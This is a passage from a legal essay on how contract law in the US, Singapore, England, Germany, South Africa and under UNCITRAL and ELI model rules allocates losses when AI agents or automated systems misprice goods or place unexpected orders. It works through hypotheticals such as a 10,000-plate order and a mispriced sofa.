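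If neither right applies, the result under section 10(3) depends on other law, including the law of mistake, and on the parties' contract. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 10* omits the words "including the law of mistake", but this probably makes no difference because the law of mistake is part of the "other law" it refers to.

A shop whose AI agent offers too large a discount is in the same position as the customer whose assistant orders too many mugs. The shop cannot use section 10(2), because no individual made the error. UETA therefore gives it no special right to avoid the contract, but the shop can still raise any defence of mistake it has.

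Section 10(2) can still help people who deal with a shop's AI agent. If a shopper types "100" in a chat when she means "10", and the agent takes the payment at once, the narrower reading clearly covers her because she made the error and the software belonged to the shop. A shop that replaces its checkout page with a chat window should therefore make its AI agent repeat the quantity and price and wait for a reply before charging the customer.

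### Other ways to deal with software errors

UETA's drafters apparently heard a warning about unpredictable software before they finished the Act. TinyFish describes a preliminary working-group memorandum that proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's own acts, while keeping defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". TinyFish's one-sentence summary does not specify how unpredictable the software would have had to be or who would have had to prove it. The final Act contains no such list, and a user can raise these points only if another rule of law makes them relevant. By contrast, the United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses unexpected actions directly.

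Virginia gives its courts more freedom under the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), the rival statute that Kaner discussed. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court may grant "appropriate relief" if their operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA, and it mainly covers software and other digital information, so it would not normally apply to mugs.

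This rule covers errors made by the software itself. If a company's AI agent buys 100 software licences instead of one from a seller's AI agent, a Virginia court could perhaps cancel the purchase or reduce it to one licence. UETA's right to undo an order does not include the option of reducing it. The drawback of the Virginia section is that a seller cannot easily know whether a completed sale will last, because the section does not define "electronic mistake" or explain what relief is appropriate.

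Under the same section, a term that an individual adds does not become part of the contract if the individual had reason to know that the electronic agent could not react to it. This rule would fit the British customer who wrote a rejected 80 per cent discount code in an order's comment box, although UCITA did not apply to that sale.

Section 20 of South Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act, 2002* presumes that a party who uses an electronic agent to make an agreement is bound by its terms, whether or not that party reviewed them. But a party who deals with an electronic agent is bound by the terms only if a human representing them could have reviewed those terms before the agreement. Nobody has to have actually read them. A shop that displays its returns policy before the sale will usually satisfy this rule, but two AI agents that come up with a new delivery charge and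 agree to it within a second may not.

Lawyers disagree about what "not bound" means. *The Legal Effect of Input Errors in Automated Transactions* (Pistorius, 2009) reports a suggestion that the contract exists but nobody can enforce it against the protected party, as with a contract made by a child. Pistorius prefers to keep the contract and replace the unreviewable terms with ones the law normally implies. Her solution works well for a delivery charge but less well if the AI agents also negotiated the price, because the law does not normally supply a price for a sofa.

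South Africa also has a version of UETA's right to undo input errors. If the individual meets the conditions, the agreement is void from the start. The rule applies only when a person "interacts directly" with someone else's electronic agent, which makes it even harder to use for a customer whose own AI agent dealt with the shop.

Zambia adopted both South African rules in its *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2009), which a new statute replaced in 2021. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) contains the rule on reviewable terms but changes the one on errors. Under Uganda's version, no contract is formed if the electronic agent itself makes a material error in a message to a person, unless several conditions are met. This looks like the protection that UETA lacks, but the conditions are confusing. One requires the electronic agent's user to return what the other person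 supplied, which is a strange condition for forming a contract. The drafters may have garbled the South African rule.

Another South African provision, section 25, could matter more for AI agents. It attributes an automatic message to the person whose system sent it, unless it is proved that the system "did not properly execute" its programming. Pistorius explains that this exception softens the common law rule that whoever installed a faulty system bore the risk.

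The exception is easy to apply to a stock system that reorders at 100 units instead of ten. It is much harder to apply to an AI agent that offers 40 per cent off after the shop has told it in plain English never to exceed 10 per cent. If that instruction is part of the agent's programming, the agent failed to execute it, and the offer may not be attributed to the shop. If the programming is only the underlying model and code, they may have run as designed, in which case the offer is still attributed to the shop.

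## What do the newer international rules say about actions nobody expected?

Under the newer international rules, whatever an AI agent does normally counts as the act of the person using it, even if nobody expected it. The rules differ on when that person can still get out of the resulting deal. Under the most important text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, this depends on what the user could have expected and what the other side knew. Unlike in South Africa, it doesn't matter whether the software properly executed its programming.

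The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law in July 2024. It is a template for national legislatures and has no legal force until they enact it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a Guide to Enactment, which explains each of the Model Law's ten articles.

The Model Law covers computer systems that can act without needing a human to review their actions. Article 1 expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. An AI agent that negotiates in its own words is usually non-deterministic, unlike a simple order form. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that software has a will of its own.

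### The user answers for the action

Article 7 determines to whom an action is attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, for example by accepting a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". A user cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

The Guide tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not need to have known about each step the software took.

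The words "for that purpose" could cause trouble. The furniture shop whose AI agent was supposed to monitor stock but ordered 50 sofas could argue that it used the agent to count sofas, not to buy them. But nobody has a stronger link to the order than the shop, and its argument is close to saying that the order was unexpected, which is not enough under article 7.

Attribution does not settle whether the shop has to pay, because other law still determines whether the order led to a binding contract and what remedies are available.

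The main objection to article 7 is that users may have little control over the software. A restaurant that subscribes to a purchasing agent did not train the model and probably cannot inspect it, but the supplier that receives the agent's order has even less control. The restaurant chose the agent, benefits from it and can often limit the agent's spending. The Model Law also leaves the restaurant free to claim against the developer, although the liability caps in many terms of service make that claim less valuable.

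### When the other side cannot rely on the action

Article 8 is an optional exception. It prevents the other party to a contract from relying on an action if two conditions both hold:

- **Expectation:** the user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- **Knowledge:** the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The expectation condition is objective. A court asks what the user could reasonably have expected when the system acted, given the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract and the parties' usual practices. The court can also consider information about how the system works, though the Guide notes that users may not understand it. During the drafting, delegates described unexpected actions as ones that would have made the user refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms.

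The Guide's focus on "the particular action" suggests that a mistake is foreseeable under article 8 only if the user could have foreseen something like it. Everyone who uses an AI agent knows that it will sometimes make mistakes, so if that general knowledge were enough, article 8 would be useless for the systems it is mainly about.

The knowledge condition covers a counterparty that knew or should have realised that the user did not expect the action, so a counterparty cannot protect itself by ignoring an obvious error.

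Article 8 applies whether the system worked as designed or was affected by a programming error, a transmission fault or outside interference. It does not cover typing errors that a person makes when dealing with an automated system. A 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts has a separate rule for those, similar to the right to undo errors in UETA.

### Ten thousand plates

Suppose a 40-seat restaurant tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 100 plates at £4 each. The agent misreads the pack size and orders 10,000, for £40,000 instead of £400. The supplier accepts the order, but the restaurant refuses the plates. Under article 7 the order is the restaurant's own, and under article 5 the restaurant cannot get out of the contract merely because no human reviewed the order. If the supplier can get more plates than it can sell, it can claim its lost profit, say £1.50 a plate, or £15,000.

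The expectation condition is probably met. The restaurant has no use for 10,000 plates and nowhere to store them, and its agent has never ordered more than 120. The condition might not be met if the agent had made the same error a month earlier and the owner had kept using it without setting a limit.

Now suppose the order goes to the restaurant's regular supplier, which has sold it about 100 plates twice a year for three years. The order is a hundred times the usual size and comes without explanation. The knowledge condition holds whether the supplier's sales manager suspects a mistake and keeps quiet or never thinks about it, because a reasonable supplier with those records would have realised that something was wrong. The supplier cannot rely on the order, so it loses its £15,000 claim.

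If the order goes instead to a new supplier that knows nothing about the restaurant, the result is probably the opposite. This supplier sells mainly to hotel chains, which often order 10,000 plates, and the order shows only a company name and a warehouse address. The knowledge condition is not met, so the restaurant owes £15,000 unless another rule, such as mistake, releases it. If the order had asked for delivery to a small restaurant, even a new supplier might have had reason to check.

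The restaurant presumably cannot meet the knowledge condition by calling the new supplier to complain after the sale. If it could, any user could escape a contract by reporting the error later.

The regular supplier could have protected itself with one email asking whether the restaurant really wanted 10,000 plates. If it had checked before packing them, it would have lost only the profit on an order its customer never wanted. The new supplier had no reason to send that email. This difference helps justify a rule under which the supplier who knows its customer does worse, though the rule may seem unfair and might discourage suppliers from looking at past orders.

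According to the Guide, Article 8 can defeat a claim that a contract exists or includes a particular term. It does not turn the order into one for 100 plates. If the restaurant and its regular supplier already had a long-term supply agreement, a court could disregard this one order and leave the agreement in place.

Article 8 would rarely help a business whose AI agent makes an ordinary-looking promise. If Olivia wrote the Raleigh emails, for example, the landlord could hardly call a short payment extension unforeseeable when the software was introduced to answer questions about rent. The tenant also had little reason to think the landlord did not expect the extension, unless court papers should have alerted her.

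### Why article 8 is optional

UNCITRAL put all of article 8 in square brackets, which means a state can adopt the rest of the Model Law without it. The prevailing view during the drafting was that existing law could already deal with unexpected actions. A special rule might also interfere with basic concepts of national law and with established trade practices. Supporters of the article thought some countries would still find it useful.

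Article 8 also fits awkwardly with the rest of the Model Law, which tries to avoid separate rules for contracts made by software and contracts made by people. If the restaurant's owner had emailed the order for 10,000 plates herself, she could not have used article 8, even if the supplier had the same reasons to suspect an error. In practice the difference may be small, because many legal systems already give relief for a mistake that the other side knew about.

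The law of mistake continues to apply alongside article 8. It usually starts with a person's false belief about the contract, but when an AI agent places an order by itself, there may be no one with any belief about that order. Singapore's courts faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about automated cryptocurrency trades. Article 8 avoids this problem by comparing the agent's action with what the user could reasonably have expected.

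A user who cannot satisfy article 8 can still plead mistake, which matters most where national law is generous to the mistaken party. German law lets a party undo a contract for certain mistakes even if the other side didn't know about them, but that party must compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. If a German court treated the agent's error as such a mistake, the restaurant might owe the new supplier the cost of packing and transport instead of £15,000 in lost profit.

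### More protection for consumers

The model rules of the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that proposes legal reforms, give consumers a wider exception. The institute's fellows adopted the rules on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules cover "digital assistants", the institute's term for AI-driven applications used in consumer transactions. Like the Model Law, they have no legal force of their own.

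The consumer is responsible for the assistant's actions by default. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) reports that article 22 limits this responsibility when the assistant's behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations. The institute's summary mentions no requirement that the trader knew or should have known about the deviation.

That could change who pays for an ordinary-looking error. Suppose the shopper's assistant orders 100 mugs instead of one from a shop that often sells mugs to cafés. The shop could probably rely on the order under article 8 of the Model Law, because it has no reason to suspect an error. But the shopper might not be bound by it under the institute's rule, as summarised.

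Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the webinar whether this is fair to traders when digital assistants behave unpredictably. Her objection is serious and applies equally to the broad reading of UETA's right to undo errors.

The best reply to Tang's objection is that the company supplying the assistant could bear the loss instead. It can add a safeguard for all its customers at once, and participants in the webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders". The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also addresses suppliers' liability to third parties. The shop could recover its loss from the supplier if that liability covers it. Otherwise, Tang's objection is much harder to answer.

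Article 6 also aims to prevent such errors by requiring suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. But Tang thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily, and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that overly rigid obligations could hold back innovation.

### Draft terms for businesses

Businesses can also agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) propose terms for contracts between businesses and for the rules of online platforms. They are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved, so it is not the institute's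 official position.

Under the draft, each business bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. The parties then choose one of four ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome":

- **Option A:** the action does not bind the user.
- **Option B:** the user can object promptly, and both parties review the action and may agree to release the user.
- **Option C:** the action does not bind the user, who must promptly tell the other party that it rejects the action or chooses to accept it.
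- **Option D:** the action does not bind the user, but only if the user promptly rejects it.

Option B gives users little protection because the other party can refuse to release them. Option C does not specify what happens if users stay silent, while option D binds users who stay silent.

The parties can also choose what counts as unexpected. It can mean an action outside the limits in their contract, one they could not reasonably have expected, or one that deviates from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. For example, an order for 10,000 plates would be unexpected under the first definition if the contract capped orders at 500, and under the third if the restaurant had set its software to buy no more than 100.

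None of the four options requires the supplier to have known that something was wrong. A supplier could therefore lose a £15,000 profit because of a setting it never saw. The reply is that the supplier agreed to this risk and could have asked for a higher price or a limit in the contract. That argument is persuasive when two businesses negotiate a supply agreement, but less so when a small seller has to accept a platform's standard terms.

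The draft is meant to reflect the Model Law's substance and cites article 7 as the source of its attribution term. But article 7 does not let a user avoid attribution solely because an outcome was unexpected, and options A, C and D come very close to allowing that. The parties may agree to this, since articles 7 and 8 both allow for agreements between them, but they should not assume that the draft terms would divide the risk as the Model Law does.

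The draft's requirement of prompt notice fills a gap in article 8, which sets no deadline. Article 8 stops only the supplier from relying on the order, so if the price of plates were rising, the restaurant might wait to see if the 10,000 plates became a bargain before deciding whether to reject them. National rules on good faith might prevent this, but a clear deadline would be simpler.

### The Commonwealth version

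*The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (Commonwealth Secretariat, 2025) offers the 56 Commonwealth countries a broader template for digital trade laws. Section 16 follows UNCITRAL's article 7 almost word for word. Section 15(4) follows article 8 but makes the knowledge condition easier to satisfy, because it is enough that the other party should have known that the user "could not reasonably have expected" the action.

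The Commonwealth version could help the restaurant against its regular supplier. Under UNCITRAL's version, the supplier might argue that it found the order strange but could not tell what the owner actually expected, since she might have been planning a festival. Under the Commonwealth version, the restaurant could win by showing the supplier should have known that no reasonable restaurant of this kind would have expected such an order.

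One objection is that suppliers should not have to judge what is reasonable for someone else's business, but the regular supplier could have asked the owner about the festival. The two versions will probably differ little in practice, because a court that finds an order plainly unreasonable will usually infer that the supplier should have known it was unexpected.

The Commonwealth's guide calls the provision optional and suggests it may be particularly helpful while businesses are still getting used to AI-driven contracts. It adds that an unexpected action does not necessarily void the whole contract. Ordinary rules on mistake, misrepresentation and unfair bargains still apply.

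### Who has enacted these rules?

No state was known to have enacted UNCITRAL's Model Law, the European Law Institute's consumer rules or the Commonwealth text by early December 2026, though a recent statute could have been missed. Atkinson (2026) reports that St Kitts and Nevis became the first Commonwealth country to begin adopting the Commonwealth text when it opened a consultation in November 2025, but a consultation does not change the law.

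Some countries have related rules of their own. In the United Arab Emirates, a 2023 law on digital trade makes business owners answerable for what their technology does, as Kern explains in *From Code to Consent*. According to Blycha and colleagues, Australia's federal statute on electronic transactions prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no human reviewed the software's actions. The Australian rule resembles article 5 of the Model Law but does not address unexpected actions.

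States may well adopt article 7 and leave out article 8. Article 8 borrows from a rule in UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, under which the recipient of a message could not rely on it if they should have known that it contained a transmission error. More than 90 states have enacted that model law, but UNCITRAL (2026) notes that few adopted this rule or several related ones. It suggests that this may be because the rules allocate risk between the parties, which article 8 also does.

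The same UNCITRAL document contains a draft that would combine UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts into one model law. The draft includes both articles, and article 8 appears without square brackets but is still described as optional. If UNCITRAL adopts the draft in that form, a legislature that copies the whole text would also adopt the rule on unexpected actions.

Differences between countries matter most for cross-border sales. Kern explains that a party to an international contract may be able to invoke its own country's law to argue that it never agreed. One country might treat an AI agent's unexpected order as invalid while another holds the buyer to it. The Model Law was meant to reduce such conflicts, but because article 8 is optional, two countries could both adopt it and still disagree about the 10,000 plates.

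## When can a seller escape a price that its software got wrong?

A seller can usually escape an absurdly low price, but rarely one only slightly too low. Between those extremes, the result depends on the country and on what the buyer knew. The seller can argue that no contract was formed. If that fails, it can ask to undo the contract for unilateral mistake, which means one party's error about a basic fact or term. Courts developed these arguments in disputes over misprinted advertisements, garbled telegrams and miscalculated building bids, and later applied them to wrong prices on websites.

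### Was there a contract at all?

A listed price is often only an invitation to customers to make offers. In *Corinthian Pharmaceutical v. Lederle Laboratories* (S.D. Ind. 1989), the drug company Lederle was about to raise the price of a vaccine to $171 a vial. Corinthian, a distributor, found out a day early and ordered 1,000 vials at $64.32 each through Lederle's telephone ordering computer, which issued a tracking number. Lederle sent 50 vials at the old price as a favour and offered the rest at $171 each.

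Corinthian sued for the other 950 vials, on which the price difference came to about $101,000, and lost. Lederle's price lists stated that it submitted its prices "without offer", so Corinthian's order was the first offer. The judge called issuing the tracking number an "automated, ministerial act" that could not amount to acceptance. Lederle had not made a pricing mistake, but a seller that has can make the same argument if its computer only logged the order.

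The argument fails if the seller's system does more than that. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), a case about mispriced printers, both sides accepted that, on the face of it, a contract existed each time the retailer's system recorded a "successful transaction".

An advertisement can also be an offer if it leaves nothing to negotiate. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), the Supreme Court of California cited the case of a Minnesota shop that had advertised particular goods at a stated price, "First Come First Served". The court held that a California car dealer makes an offer when it advertises a particular car at a particular price, because a state statute forbids dealers to refuse to sell at the advertised price.

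An AI agent's quote is harder than a price list to present as a mere invitation to make an offer. Suppose a furniture shop's AI agent tells a customer, "I can let you have this sofa for $670 if you order today." The message states the goods, the price and how to accept, and it is addressed to one person. Most customers would reasonably take it as an offer.

The shop could follow Lederle's example and state beside the chat that it accepts orders only by a later email. That would give the shop time to catch an error, but only if someone checks the price before the email goes out. If the same AI agent sends the email a second later, the shop has accepted the order at the wrong price.

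### The American rule and the underpriced Jaguar

If there is a contract, an American seller can turn to section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. It can undo the contract if all of these conditions hold:

- it made a mistake about a basic assumption on which it entered the contract;
- the mistake has a material effect on the exchange, to the seller's disadvantage;
- the seller does not bear the risk of the mistake under section 154;
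- either enforcement would be unconscionable, meaning intolerably one-sided, or the buyer had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

*Donovan* shows how a seller can succeed against a buyer who suspected nothing. In April 1997 a Lexus dealer asked a local newspaper to replace a 1995 Jaguar in its advertisement with a 1994 model at $25,995. The newspaper changed the price but not the car, so the 1995 Jaguar was advertised at 32 per cent ($12,000) below the $37,995 that the dealer intended to charge.

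Brian Donovan had seen other 1995 Jaguars for $8,000 to $10,000 more. He took a test drive, noticed the worn tyres and what looked like rust, and offered to write a cheque for the advertised price. The sales manager apologised, refused to sell at that price and offered to pay for his fuel and time. Donovan declined and sued for breach of contract.

The trial judge found that Donovan had not known about the error, so the dealer had to show that enforcement would be unconscionable. The Supreme Court of California held that it would be. The dealer had paid $35,000 for the car and would have lost more than $9,000 on it, while Donovan would have gained $12,000 just by presenting a cheque.

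Two of the six judges dissented. Justice Werdegar objected that the dealer had never asked to undo the contract and that nobody had argued unconscionability at the trial. She also suspected that the sale would have done the dealer little economic harm. Her last point is fair, because the majority measured the loss against the price of one car and did not consider how easily a Lexus dealership could absorb it.

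The same court had been stricter in 1902, in a case about a telegraph company that garbled a seller's price. It indicated that the wrong price could bind the seller unless the buyer knew of the error or had reason to suspect it. An AI agent that misstates its deployer's price is in much the same position as the telegraph company. The old rule would bind the deployer to any believable misquote, but the deployer can escape under *Donovan* if the consequences of enforcing the price are harsh enough.

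*Donovan* also helps deployers when nobody had any belief about the particular deal, a problem familiar from *Quoine v B2C2*. The *Donovan* court described the dealer's mistake as not knowing that the advertisement contained a wrong price. A shop that does not know what its AI agent has just offered is ignorant in the same way.

### England and Singapore: what did the buyer know?

Under the objective test, English law normally holds a seller to the price that a reasonable buyer would have understood, even if the result is harsh. The seller can escape if the buyer knew that the seller did not mean that price. This exception comes from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which Mr Justice Hannen said that a person is not bound by a promise in a sense that the other side knew he did not intend.

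The standard example is *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939). The sellers offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece. There were about three skins to a pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The trade usually priced skins by the piece, and the parties had negotiated on that basis. The judge concluded that the buyer must have known about the mistake, so there was no contract.

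The mistake has to concern a term of the contract, such as the price, and not just what the goods are worth. If a shop doesn't know that a table is a valuable antique and tells its AI agent to sell it for £200, the shop has to keep to that bad bargain, because the agent quoted the price the shop intended.

*Digilandmall* is the closest of these older cases to a modern pricing error. On 8 January 2003, an employee of a related company who was working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 on three live websites. The retailer noticed five days later, when a prospective customer asked whether the price was right. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers.

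In *Chwee Kin Keong and others v. Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), a Singapore High Court case, six friends ordered 1,606 printers that a retailer had mispriced. They expected to pay about S$106,000 for an order that would have cost about S$6.2 million at the proper price. They sued when the retailer refused to deliver.

The buyers' own messages badly hurt their case. When someone told the first buyer in an online chat that the price was probably wrong, he replied that he would buy "as many as I can!" He then emailed 54 friends and business associates to say that he did not know whether the price was an error. Others looked up the printer's normal price before ordering, but said they did so only to work out their profit. The trial judge found that all six buyers knew about the mistake, and the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that they could not enforce the sales.

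The appeal judges also held that if the buyer actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void, meaning that it never existed. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as actual knowledge. If the buyer merely should have known, the contract stands unless the buyer also behaved improperly, for example by suspecting an error and keeping quiet. In that case, a court may set the contract aside on terms that protect other people. The distinction matters if a buyer has already resold a printer to someone who knew nothing about the error, because that person cannot acquire rights under a void contract.

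One of the six buyers telephoned the retailer later that day to confirm his orders, but nobody returned his call. He argued that calling proved his good faith. The judges took it as a sign that he had doubted the price all along, and said he should have waited until morning before ordering. That seems right, because a buyer who asks only after ordering has already tried to secure the bargain.

English law is less clear when a buyer should have known of the mistake but did not. A leading textbook that the Singapore judges quoted called the point unclear in 1999. In *Great Peace Shipping v Tsavliris* (2002), England's Court of Appeal rejected a separate power to set contracts aside for mistakes that both parties share. Two later High Court decisions accepted that the power survives for one-sided mistakes, so an English judge may or may not be able to take Singapore's middle course.

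### Germany: cancel the sale and pay for the trouble

German law is more generous to the seller. Under section 119 of the Civil Code, a person can rescind a declaration that contains a slip, such as a typing error, even if the other side could not have noticed it. Section 120 extends this to declarations that a person or system transmits incorrectly. Under section 122, whoever rescinds must compensate the other side for losses from relying on the declaration, unless the other side knew or should have known about the error.

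The Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to the sale of a laptop on 26 January 2005, in a decision that Ackermann (2013) analyses in detail. An employee of an online shop had entered a price of €2,650 in its stock system, but faulty software changed the price to €245 while copying it to the website. A customer ordered the laptop, and the shop's system automatically emailed an acknowledgement of the order and a notice that the dispatch department was processing it. The court treated the notice as acceptance. The shop delivered the laptop with an invoice for €245.

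The court still let the shop rescind. It saw no difference between a seller who mistypes a price and a seller whose software corrupts it. The judges said that the error continued to affect the acceptance, even though it had occurred when the software filled in the website, before there was any contract, and the acceptance had gone out automatically.

Ackermann finds this explanation vague, because probably nobody at the shop had any belief about the price when the email went out. He thinks the court was really treating the mistake at the pricing stage as the shop's own, and he supports the result. In his view, a business that divides its work between staff and software should be no worse off than a trader who does everything personally, but also no better off, so it should bear any risk of error that arises only from how it has organised itself.

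A 2009 decision of the same court shows a limit on the right to rescind. The issuer of some gold-linked securities had published terms that made it liable for ten times the intended amount. Its employee had forgotten to enter a ratio, and staff at another firm had filled in the ratio for silver. The staff typed the figure they intended, but their reason for choosing it was mistaken. German law gives no relief for errors in a person's reasons, so the issuer could not rescind.

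AI agents can make either sort of error. If a shop's AI agent looks up a price of €2,650 and writes €265, the laptop decision fits well. If it wrongly concludes that a new sofa is a damaged display model and discounts it, its error looks more like confusing gold with silver, so the shop would probably have to honour the price. A court might have trouble telling which error occurred, since an AI agent's account of how it reached a price may not be accurate.

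Where the German right to rescind applies, it divides the loss sensibly, because the customer recovers wasted costs such as van hire but does not get the discount. The drawback is that customers cannot count on a bargain even when the price looked ordinary. However, the seller loses the right if it delays after discovering the error.

### A sofa at 5, 33 and 98 per cent below the intended price

Suppose an American furniture shop buys a sofa for $650 and means to sell it for $1,000, but its AI agent quotes a lower price. We leave aside for now whether the shop has taken on the risk of such errors.

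At 5 per cent below, the quote is $950 and the shop still earns $300. The percentage alone does not rule out relief. The Supreme Court of California listed errors of 6 and 7 per cent among examples of significant price mistakes, but these came from construction bids, where a small error can consume the whole profit. Nobody would call it unconscionable to sell this sofa for $950, and no customer would suspect a mistake, so the shop has to honour the price.

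At 33 per cent below, the quote is $670. The percentage is almost the same as in *Donovan*, but the car dealer there faced a loss of $9,000, while the shop would still make $20. Furniture shops often advertise a third off, so the customer has little reason to suspect an error. The shop would probably have to sell. Its case would be much better if the sofa had cost it $900, because it would then lose $230.

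The shop might point out that its AI agent had given the same quote to 400 customers, which would cost it $132,000 in all. But each customer has a separate contract, and *Donovan* does not address whether a court may add up the losses, because the case concerned a single Jaguar. Adding them up would make each customer's rights depend on how many strangers had received the same offer, but if the court ignored the total, one fault could ruin a small shop.

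If the quote is 98 per cent too low, it is $20. The mispriced printers in Singapore were also about 98 per cent too cheap. The customer clearly has reason to know of the mistake, so the shop does not need to prove unconscionability, though it easily could. An English court would release the shop if the customer realised that the price was a mistake, as almost anyone would. A German shop that could rescind would owe no compensation, because the customer should have noticed the mistake.

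These answers assume that the customer sees only a price, but an AI agent can also explain the price. If it adds that the sofa has a torn cover and the shop needs the space, even $200 becomes believable. The customer can also ask whether the price is right, and an honest customer who receives a plausible answer has much less reason to suspect a mistake.

In California, a buyer who gets that answer may still lose the bargain. In *Elsinore v. Kastorff* (1960), which the judges in *Donovan* followed, a school district asked a building contractor whether his figures were correct, and he said they were. The court still released him from a bid that was 7 per cent too low. His assurance protected the district from any suggestion that it should have known of the mistake, but not from the argument that enforcing the bid would be unconscionable.

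Conversations with AI agents also leave a record of what the customer was thinking, as the chat messages did in the Singapore case, and of whether the customer pressed for a discount.

Even a seller with a good case should act quickly, because California law requires prompt notice from anyone who wants to rescind a contract. A court can also order the seller to compensate the buyer. If the buyer has relied on the price in a way that nobody can reverse, the court may refuse to undo the contract.

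### Has the deployer taken the risk of error?

A deployer's general knowledge that AI agents make mistakes could defeat the defence of mistake under section 154 of the *Restatement*. A party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract says so, if it went ahead knowing that it had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts, or if a court places the risk on it because that is reasonable in the circumstances.

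The argument against the deployer is that it chose to remain ignorant of wrong quotes, because having someone approve each quote would cost money. It keeps those savings, so it should also bear the loss when a quote is wrong. It probably also keeps the extra money when its AI agent quotes too much, since few customers ever find out. If it could cancel every underpriced sale while keeping the overpriced ones, it would profit from its software's errors. Ackermann's view that organisational risks should stay with the organisation supports this argument, although he was not writing about AI agents.

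The deployer can reply, as under article 8 of the Model Law, that knowing errors happen is different from doubting this particular price. Car dealers know that newspapers misprint advertisements, and the dealer in *Donovan* had not checked the final proof. But the Supreme Court of California refused to put the risk on the dealer, because ordinary carelessness does not bar relief. The court wrote that "[n]o consumer reasonably can expect 100 percent accuracy" in so many advertised prices. Employers also know that their employees make mistakes, and if that knowledge were enough to assume the risk, no employer could ever escape a contract because of an employee's mistake.

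An earlier California case, *Kemper v. Los Angeles* (1951), also supports the deployer. A contractor had left a $301,769 item out of its bid, on a form which stated that the city would not release bidders "on account of errors". The court held that even this wording did not cover clerical errors. It distinguished them from errors of judgment, where the contract is at least the one the bidder meant to make.

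That distinction suggests a sensible limit on when a shop can escape a price set by its AI agent. If the agent drops a digit from a price, the error is clerical, and the shop should be able to plead mistake. If the shop lets the agent bargain, and the agent takes a third off the price to keep a customer who would have paid in full, the error is one of judgment. The shop delegated that judgment and should accept the result, as it would if a salesperson gave too large a discount.

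What the deployer did to prevent errors should also matter. Suppose an AI agent gives 10,000 quotes a month, ten of them are wrong, and each wrong quote costs the shop $300. If a person needs a minute to check each quote and earns $24 an hour, checking them all costs $4,000 and saves at most $3,000, so it is reasonable not to check them. But a rule in the checkout software that blocks any sale below cost is cheap and would stop the worst errors, so a shop without one has a weaker case for escaping the price.

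A shop is in an even worse position if it has seen its AI agent misquote the same sofa three times and leaves it running. In *Donovan*, the judges treated the mistake as isolated, noted that there was no sign of "deliberate indifference" to errors, and described the dealer's procedures for correcting them. A deployer that ignores its own error logs could not rely on those findings. Under section 157 of the *Restatement*, it might even lose the defence for failing to act in good faith and deal fairly.

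On balance, using an AI agent should not by itself make a seller bear the risk of every error the agent makes. Otherwise a shop would have to sell a sofa for $20 to a customer who knew the price was wrong. The case for leaving the risk with the seller is strongest where the price was believable, the customer was honest and a simple safeguard would have caught the error.

### Can the small print shift the risk?

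A seller can try to avoid relying on the law of mistake by including a term that lets it cancel sales made at the wrong price. An English case shows how such a term can fail, although it involved a betting game and not a price from an AI agent. In the High Court case *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025), a customer of the betting company Paddy Power spun a jackpot wheel on her iPad in October 2020. The screen showed that she had won £1,097,132.71. The company paid her £20,265.14 because its random number generator had selected a smaller prize and a programming error had made the screen show the wrong one.

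Paddy Power relied on terms under which its server records prevailed over what the screen showed and it was not liable for system errors. Mrs Durber complained that these were buried in 44 pages of closely typed text. Mr Justice Ritchie gave judgment in her favour without a full trial, and the BBC's *Gardener wins case against Paddy Power over £1m prize* reports that she was entitled to the entire sum. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Exclusion of liability* (2025) explains that the judge considered the terms unusual and onerous. The company had not drawn enough attention to them, so they were not part of the contract. His comments on this point were not essential to the decision, so they do not bind other courts.

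The judge did not list unilateral mistake among the issues, and the doctrine would probably not have helped Paddy Power. A jackpot is supposed to be far larger than the stake, so a player who wins one has no reason to think the figure is wrong.

A retailer's term about pricing errors is less surprising than a term that overrides what a winning player sees on the screen, so a court might accept it more readily. As with a disclaimer of authority, the retailer would still be wise to put the term next to the AI agent's quote. If it is on page 30 of the conditions, a customer may not find it until after paying for the new sofa and giving away the old one.

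## Whose knowledge counts when software deals with software?

Relief for a pricing mistake often depends on what the buyer knew. When AI agents make the deal for both sides, nobody may have seen the price until afterwards, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Courts applying article 8 of the Model Law would face the same problem.

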